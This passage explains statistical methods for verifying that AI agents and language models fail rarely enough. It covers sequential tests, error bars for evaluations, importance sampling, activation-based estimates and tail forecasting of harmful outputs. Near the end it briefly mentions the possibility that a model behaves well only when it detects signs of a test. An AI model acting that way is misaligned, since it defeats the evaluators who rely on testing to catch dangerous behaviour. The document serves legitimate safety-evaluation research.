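1. Start the record with two invented results, a 0 and a 1.
2. Run one trial and add its return to the record.
3. Recalculate the average, the variance and the required n.
4. If the record contains at least n results, stop. Accept the policy if the average is above the pass mark, and reject it otherwise.
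5. If not, run another trial. Reject the policy if the allotted computing steps run out.

Without the invented results, a policy that succeeded on its first trial would have an average of 1 and no observed variance. The formula would then require zero trials, so the procedure would accept the policy immediately.

Suppose that r* = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the pass mark is 0.9, and that every trial succeeds. Once the record has j results, one of them is the invented failure. The average is 1 − 1/j, the variance is (1/j)(1 − 1/j), and the stopping condition simplifies to

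0.1j − 1 ≥ 1.96 × √(1 − 1/j)

The acceptance condition first holds at j = 30, so VerifyNorm accepts the policy after 28 real trials. One early failure would extend the test to 46 trials, and two would extend it to 62.

Agent B, which fails totally once in 50 attempts, has a 0.98²⁸ or about 57% chance of 28 successes in a row, so the procedure will often accept it before any failure occurs. Accepting B is correct, because its expected return of 0.98 is well above 0.9. But a policy that never fails would produce the same record, so the tester can't tell whether B ever fails, on which instances, or whether a failure means a late parcel or a depot fire.

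### Verification as part of a task's difficulty

A blind search also has to test each policy it tries, so Hernández-Orallo adds the number of trials B to the length and running time that make up a task's difficulty:

difficulty = min [L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) + log₂ B(π, μ)]

In the invented example with a tolerance of 0.2 on the dot task, the program that throws 50 points has a difficulty of about 71 before verification is counted. Its expected return of 0.8495 is close to the pass mark of 0.8, so verifying it takes roughly 200 trials and raises its difficulty to about 79. The counting program is always right, so verifying it takes only 13 trials and raises its difficulty from 310 to about 314.

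A policy just above the threshold may save a few steps per attempt, but it takes so many more trials to verify that a slightly better policy can require fewer steps overall. Counting verification steps therefore partly corrects the tendency for the acceptable policy with the fewest steps per attempt to pass only narrowly.

### The rule of three

For tasks with only right and wrong answers, we can calculate the necessary run of successes without the normal approximation. A policy that fails in a share ε of attempts has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of succeeding n times in a row. To keep this at or below 5%, we need

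n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3 / ε

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At a tolerance of 0.1 the exact answer is 29 trials, one more than VerifyNorm requires.

The agreement is partly luck. VerifyNorm needs a run of about (1 + z)/ε − 2 successes, where the 1 comes from the invented failure. At 95% confidence, 1 + z is 2.96, which happens to be close to the ln 20 in the exact calculation. At 99% confidence, VerifyNorm accepts after 34 successes, but the exact calculation requires 44. A policy that fails in 10% of attempts has a 2.8% chance of 34 successes in a row, which is above the 1% limit for 99% confidence.

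After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 28 trials that verified the mean thus show only that the failure rate is below about one in ten. Showing that total failures occur less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 trials without one, and showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure.

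### Error bars on language-model tests

In language-model testing, researchers disagree about when the normal approximation is good enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for any test with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for thousands of questions but not for fewer than a few hundred. (CLT stands for central limit theorem, the mathematical justification for the approximation.)

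Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results from models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The intervals fail most obviously when a model answers everything correctly, because the estimated variance is then zero and the error bar has zero width, which implies certainty that the model is perfect.

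Policy B has a 13% chance of no failures in 100 trials, so the usual 95% interval contains its true mean only about 87% of the time. A larger test can have the same problem if failures are rarer. A policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 questions. The number of questions needed depends on how many failures the tester can expect to see, so "a few hundred" is not a safe minimum for a policy that almost always succeeds.

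Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that stays wide even when every answer is right. The other is a Bayesian interval that initially assumes every accuracy is equally likely. In effect, it adds one success and one failure to the record, as VerifyNorm does, but it doesn't then treat the result as normally distributed. For 28 successes in 28 trials, both 95% intervals have a lower end of about 0.88, as does the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious in general, but that caution may be welcome when a wrong acceptance is much worse than a wrong rejection.

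### Bounds for partial scores

The exact binomial calculation works only when each trial is scored right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality covers any returns between 0 and 1. With n trials, the chance that the observed average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). This bound requires many trials because it doesn't use the variance and has to hold in the worst case. At a tolerance of 0.1, it requires 150 perfect trials.

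Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a bound that takes the variance into account. Their aim is close to Hernández-Orallo's. The user chooses a minimum expected return, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a δ, and the algorithm may propose a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. They estimate a new policy's return from records of other policies, which avoids running a bad one. When a tester runs the policy directly, their lower bound becomes

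r̂ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where s² is the observed variance. The last term remains even if every trial succeeds, so the bound never mistakes a perfect record for certainty.

They compared it with two approximate methods, a t-test and a bootstrap (which repeatedly resamples the data), by estimating the mean of a distribution with a few very high values. The exact bound was never wrong in 100,000 repetitions, so it was far more cautious than the permitted 5% error rate required. The t-test was also cautious at first. But catastrophic failures produce rare values that are very low, and the t-test then errs dangerously by setting its lower bound too high. After 28 trials of B, there is a 57% chance that this bound is exactly 1, above the true mean of 0.98.

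Exact bounds can still be practical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) includes an online advertising example in which the existing policy had a click rate of 0.00432. From 100,000 recorded interactions, the exact method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate, which was enough to show an improvement. The new policy's actual rate was about 0.00496.

### Checking after every trial

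The binomial, Hoeffding and Thomas bounds assume that the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. VerifyNorm checks after every trial, which gives a bad policy many chances to pass. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that this can stop a test too early, and suggests running extra trials, for instance 30, to confirm an acceptance.

At a tolerance of 0.1, an exact test can accept a policy after 29 trials with no failures, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. Used alone, each test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that fails slightly more than 10% of the time. A tester who applies all three in turn as trials accumulate, stopping at the first pass, has about a 9% chance of accepting it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a familiar version of this problem, in which a team watches an agent's reliability figure and releases the agent when the figure looks good.

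*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains a method called testing by betting. A gambler starts with €1 and bets before each trial that the policy will succeed, at odds that would be fair if it failed 10% of the time. If the policy fails at least that often, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that their money ever reaches €20 is at most one in twenty. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and accept the policy once the money reaches €20.

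Suppose the gambler bets so that each success multiplies their money by 1.089 and each failure cuts it to a fifth, which is the best bet if the true failure rate is 2%. They reach €20 after 36 successes in a row, or after 56 trials if one early trial fails. Betting everything each time would take only 29 successes in a row, but a single failure would leave the gambler with nothing to bet.

The table gives the number of consecutive successes each method requires at 95% confidence. The betting row uses the best bet for a failure rate of one fifth of the tolerance.

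| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.001 | Allows a check after every trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyNorm | 28 | 146 | 2,958 | checks, but without a correction |
| Exact binomial | 29 | 149 | 2,995 | no |
| Betting | 36 | 185 | 3,743 | yes |
| Thomas and colleagues | 88 | 432 | 8,609 | no |
| Hoeffding | 150 | 3,745 | about 1.5 million | no |

Betting needs about a quarter more trials than the exact binomial test, but it also works with partial scores, so it is usually the better choice for a tester who wants to stop early. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses betting to build a range for a model's accuracy that stays valid however long the test runs.

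Zhou and colleagues apply it to updates of a language model, where a second model predicts which answers are correct and people check only some of them. When people checked mostly the answers the second model was unsure about, raising that model's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of human checks needed. A confident prediction could still be badly wrong, and because people rarely checked such predictions, each one they did check had to stand for many others. The gambler therefore had to keep every bet small in case one went wrong. Zhou and colleagues instead check each answer with a probability at least proportional to how far its true score could fall below the prediction.

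### Testing many policies

Testing several policies also raises the chance of accepting a bad one. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two at the same δ can double that chance, so they use a fifth of their data to choose a single candidate and keep the rest for one final test.

Hernández-Orallo's search has this problem on a much larger scale, because each extra bit of program length roughly doubles the number of programs it tries. If it tests 1,000 policies that each fail 20% of the time, about two will succeed 28 times in a row by chance. Now suppose it tests 2¹⁰⁰ programs that each fail at least 10% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting any of them below 5%, we need to require n successes in a row, where 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 687.

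PAC learning includes this kind of correction because its guarantee has to cover the rule the learner picks out of many, whereas VerifyNorm guarantees at most one policy at a time. Hernández-Orallo calls the connection he draws with PAC learning superficial.

### Trials that resemble each other

All of these counts are too low if the trials share causes of failure. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Accounting for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as wide, so the test was only as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

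Miller advises against making a language model's output less random during the test to reduce the variance, unless the model will run that way in use. In one of his examples, a model has an expected score of 2/3 with its normal randomness and 3/4 without it. If the pass mark were 0.7, the tester would correctly accept the less random policy but then release the one with normal randomness, which falls below the mark.

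Betting allows some dependence between trials, but the gambler's odds must be fair given everything that has happened so far. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the extreme case, in which one random event decides every outcome. Suppose an agent installs correctly 90% of the time. If it always succeeds after a correct installation and always fails otherwise, its expected return is 0.9, but it has a 90% chance of passing a test of any length without a failure. Only fresh installations would reveal the problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for agents with dangerous capabilities depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

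## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A failure can be too rare to show up in any practical test and still happen regularly in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chatbot where one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make it comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred.

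Changing the statistic doesn't help. If the chatbot scores 0 on those prompts and 1 on all others, its test results will probably have a mean of 1, a minimum of 1 and a variance of 0. The true CVaR for the worst millionth of attempts is 0.99, but in a test of a million attempts, the worst millionth is a single attempt, which will almost certainly be a success. An evaluator who wants to use a tail statistic needs some way to estimate the tail.

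### The limits of ordinary testing

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its self-driving car is worth using only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without a crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 50 miles per hour would need nearly seven years to cover that distance, and a software update in the meantime could make the evidence obsolete.

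Engineers who write aircraft software faced this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability such software needs, because the tests would take far too long. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and found that these still require too much testing.

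Multiplying the failure rates of redundant programs gives their joint failure rate only if the programs fail independently. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program and each version runs for 100,000 hours without failing. Each then has a failure rate below about 3 in 100,000 per hour, and multiplying the two rates gives roughly one joint failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. Both teams may mishandle the same difficult case. To rule this out by testing, an evaluator would have to show that joint failures occur less than once in a billion hours, which takes as long as testing a single version to that standard.

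*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For equipment that works continuously, the strictest level permits at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so a test would need about 34,000 years of operation without one.

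These calculations all assume that the tester samples test cases as they occur in use and learns only whether each attempt failed. Methods for estimating rarer failures change one of those two conditions.

### Searching for failures and reweighting them

*Importance sampling* tests the instances that are likely to cause failures more often than they occur in use, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of instance x in use, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails on it. Then

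failure probability = Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

The evaluator therefore draws instances from q, weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), and divides the sum of the weights by the number of attempts. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives some probability to every instance on which the agent can fail.

For example, suppose one parcel in 10,000 goes to an island, and a delivery agent loses 30% of those and no others. Its failure rate is 3 in 100,000, and a test of 1,000 randomly chosen parcels has a 97% chance of finding no failure. If the evaluator sends half of the 1,000 test parcels to islands, the agent will lose about 150 of them. Each loss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 150 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again 3 in 100,000. The estimate's typical error is about 8%, and matching that precision with randomly chosen parcels would take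 nearly six million of them.

This method can miss a kind of failure that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Suppose the agent also loses every parcel to certain mountain villages, which receive one in 10,000 of all parcels. The true failure rate is now 13 in 100,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 non-island test parcels is for these villages, in which case the estimate stays near 3 in 100,000. If one is, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 16 times the true rate. The estimate is therefore too low about 95% of the time, even though it is still correct on average.

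Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's chance of failure from the starting conditions of an attempt, so that the evaluator didn't have to guess where failures occur. They trained it on data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often and, they assumed, in similar situations. The final agent's own failures were too rare to supply enough data. One agent, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, and its entire training had taken 300,000.

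They chose test instances by drawing starting conditions at random and keeping each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. This rule keeps a tenth of the conditions with a predicted risk of 1% and a hundredth of those with a predicted risk of 0.01%. If the predictions are right, no other rule based on the starting conditions gives a more precise estimate. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average as long as no condition with a real risk has a predicted risk of zero.

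They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car that failed when it hit a wall.

| Attempts needed | Car, random tests | Car, guided tests | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

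Guided search found a first failure with 198 times fewer attempts for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took only 14 times fewer attempts for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. The reduction was smaller because an estimate has to cover every weak spot, while a search can stop after finding one.

In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 random attempts, 36 of them had never fallen, so random testing couldn't rank them. Guided testing picked a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen at random from those 36.

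The method depends on weak agents failing in the same ways as strong ones. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random tests' result whenever they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random tests alone, but it doesn't help if the new failures are too rare for random tests to find.

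### Rare responses to one prompt

A list of instances also doesn't capture failures caused by randomness in a language model's output. The model chooses each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt safely a million times and then produce something harmful. To estimate how often this happens, an evaluator can sample from a second distribution that makes the harmful response more common, then reweight the results.

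The weights are hard to control because each one is a product over all the tokens in the response. If the original model is 10% more likely than the second distribution to choose each token, a 100-token response has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, so a few such responses can determine the whole estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, obtained usable estimates for events as rare as one in a billion, such as particular tokens appearing in a response. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling on the events they could verify best. The estimates are still rough. On the smaller of their two models, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An evaluator could use such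 an estimate to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in 5 million.

The larger model that Yang and colleagues studied had about 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. They couldn't study bigger models because checking an estimator takes a huge number of samples. They compare their work with *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which dealt with more frequent harmful outputs, around one in 10,000, and reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20.

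In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second distribution by sampling only from the original model. They use the model's internal signals to judge which unfinished responses are more likely to end in the rare event, and regularly shift their sampling effort towards those.

Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling works by causing many failures, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. A humanoid falling over in a simulator harms nobody, but an agent with access to real accounts or files could do harm when it fails, so its evaluator would first need a convincing imitation of them.

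### Estimating from a model's internals

Some failures are so hard to trigger that no search will find one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the extreme example of a program that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string. But anyone who knows how the function scrambles its input can estimate the probability of that string as one in 2²⁵⁶, without seeing the program produce it.

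Wu and Hilton tried to do something similar for neural networks. They fed three small language models random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a model would rank one particular token as the most likely continuation. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input.

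Their main method uses the model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. The last set of activations completely determines which token ranks highest. Wu and Hilton split each set into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and combined every a with every b:

estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives the rare token) / n²

With n = 65,536 runs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.

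Suppose a parcel is lost only when a van breaks down on the same day that the depot mislabels its load. In 1,000 days of records, each problem occurred once, on different days. Pairing every van record with every depot record gives a million combinations, one of which has both problems. The estimate is therefore one lost parcel in a million days, even though the records contain no lost parcels. This assumes that the two problems are independent. If a cold spell causes both, they will coincide far more often, and the estimate will be much too low.

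In the original comparison, importance sampling beat this method, which beat ordinary sampling. The importance sampling searched over input strings, and a version that accounted for combinations of tokens worked best on the larger models. Wu and Hilton still consider methods based on activations promising, because a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure without first finding an example of it.

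Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test and found a problem with the comparison. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which turned these zeros into small positive numbers. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probabilities can't fit such a curve, and zero is the worst possible estimate for a real danger. The activation-based method instead overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events.

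Parulekar and Liu's own method, an application of *multilevel splitting*, breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

The score measures how close a set of activations comes to producing the token, and L_K is the score at which the activations produce it. For example, a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps with a probability of one in ten each. At every step, the program discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The method requires a mathematical description of which activations are normal for the model, and the estimate is wrong when that description is wrong.

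Which method is better depends on how errors are weighted. When tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates count equally, splitting does better than the older activation method on two of the three models and ties on the third. Wu and Hilton's measure of error penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily, and the older method does better by that measure because it tends to overestimate. The heavier penalty seems right for an acceptance test, since an underestimate can let a dangerous agent through. But a method whose estimates are always far too high would lead the evaluator to reject every agent, so the evaluator needs to know roughly how large the method's errors are.

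All of this work concerns single tokens in small models, with random strings as input. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer worried about one token could filter it out. Harmful plans and actions involve long sequences of tokens, and nobody has yet shown that the activation methods work for those.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A third approach is to measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* p as the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt with p = 0.0001 will usually look harmless, but it is more worrying than one with p = 0.000001.

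They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

where higher means riskier. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, results from extreme value theory (the branch of statistics concerned with maxima) suggest that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n prompts in use, they find the point where the line reaches a share of 1/n:

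Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has p = 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴, and the tenth riskiest has p = 10⁻⁶. The tenth highest score among 1,000 prompts is roughly the highest expected among 100. So with ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrank from 6 to 4, or to two thirds. A straight line through these scores means that the exponent shrinks to two thirds again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

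| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, about 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, about 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, about 6.5% (forecast) |

The evaluator can also forecast the chance of at least one failure in use, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) if each prompt receives one response. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

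Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a straight line fitted to only the highest scores. This supports using only the highest scores, because scores from the many harmless prompts are of little use for predicting the few risky ones.

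However, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but an evaluator can't tell in advance which ones will be badly wrong.

The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the test prompts came from the same source as the ones they represented. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to much larger numbers, but checking this directly would take millions or billions of prompts.

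### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the line. The highest scores must continue to follow it all the way to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of input that have the highest scores in use. They also show where the error comes from:

forecast − highest actual score ≈ T + C − G

T is the effect of luck in the test. The riskiest of 1,000 prompts is treated as a one-in-1,000 prompt, but it may be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 prompt. When the forecast is based on the ten highest scores, this tends to make it slightly too high. C is the effect of curvature in the tail. If the scores rise faster than a straight line as inputs get rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. G is the effect of a rare, risky kind of input that occurs in use but that the test happened to miss. It is never negative, so it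 can only make the forecast too low.

To test the method on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

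In one case, with the model Qwen3-0.6B, 250 prompts were used to forecast the highest score among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of more than 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. This case was chosen to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of held-out prompts had larger underestimates.

These results are much worse than those of the earlier experiments, where 34% of estimates were too low. The prompts may explain part of the difference. A language model wrote the earlier ones from a single instruction for each substance, so they were probably fairly similar, whereas toxic messages from real people vary widely.

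### Inputs that the test does not contain

A better curve can reduce the error from curvature, but no curve can correct for a kind of input missing from the test. Suppose two chatbots behave identically except on one prompt in a hundred million, where one is safe and the other causes a disaster. If both receive the same million random prompts, there is a 99% chance that none is of the dangerous kind and the two records are identical, including every elicitation probability. Any rule based only on the records must then treat the chatbots alike. If it accepts the safe one 95% of the time, it accepts the dangerous one at least 94% of the time.

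This argument applies to any forecasting method, including straight lines, curves and methods not yet invented. It doesn't apply if the evaluator has other information. An evaluator who suspects which prompts are dangerous can test them deliberately, and one who understands the network's internals may be able to tell that it would fail on inputs it has never received.

Wu and Hilton mention a more general idea, motivated by the possibility that a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. The evaluator could draw test inputs from a distribution so broad that every input the model might ever receive has some chance of appearing, however small. A single dangerous input would then be extremely rare rather than missing, and the evaluator could try to estimate its probability with methods like theirs. This would require far more powerful methods than today's, and a definition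 of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident on a nonsensical input.

A shift in the inputs after the test causes the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost the same by two standard measures of similarity, yet their highest values can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. An evaluator who sees similar inputs after the test therefore can't conclude that the worst case is unchanged.

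### Training a model to fail predictably

Instead of improving the forecast, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the highest test scores, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce

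Σ wⱼ · (forecastⱼ − actual scoreⱼ)²

where j runs over the highest deployment scores, those beyond the range of the test set, and the weights wⱼ give equal importance to each tenfold increase in the number of inputs.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Training without a safeguard reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore let each score influence training only when doing so would lower the risk on that input.

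They tried the method on an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps and the rest had none. A test set of 96 layouts therefore had an 87% chance of including no layouts with traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 had a 94% chance of including at least one. The risk score was the agent's *regret*, the difference between its expected return and the best possible one. The table shows how much each method reduced the forecast error on new layouts. The last column is the square root of the one before and indicates the reduction in a typical error.

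| Method | Squared error divided by | Typical error divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, same agent | 6 | 2.4 |
| Training for higher return | 15 | 3.9 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | 14 | 3.7 |
| Training for higher return, then correcting the forecast | 26 | 5.1 |
| Training for an accurate forecast, then correcting it | 52 | 7.2 |

By itself, the new training improved the forecast no more than ordinary training for higher return did. Much of the improvement may come from the agent performing better. Its worst regret fell by a factor of 3.5, and dividing every regret by 3.5 would reduce the squared error by a factor of about 12 without changing the shape of the tail. The clearest evidence for the method is its advantage after correction, which suggests that the remaining errors were more regular.

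The result was stronger in the password experiment, where the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and correction, separately or together, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Because the risk score covered only the first token of each reply, the model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model with the same training. That model revealed the password in 388 replies before the training and in none afterwards.

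On the toxic prompts, the first attempts at training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version, which kept the model as close as possible to the original, left it able to answer normally and cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. This means a typical error shrank by a factor of only about 1.8, and the forecast got worse for seven of the 40 sets of prompts.

In the error formula, training can reduce C by straightening a curved tail. It can reduce G by making the model safer on rare, risky inputs, which brings their scores closer to the line. It can't remove the luck in T, although lower and more tightly grouped scores reduce the effect of that luck.

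All of this requires a training set that contains the rare inputs. The grid agent trained on layouts with traps, and the password model trained on the same kinds of adversarial prompts it later faced. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on kinds of input that had appeared in training. They expect the method to be most useful to developers who must make many forecasts from small tests. If a dangerous prompt occurs once in a hundred million, a training set of a million prompts would have the same 99% chance of missing it as the original test.
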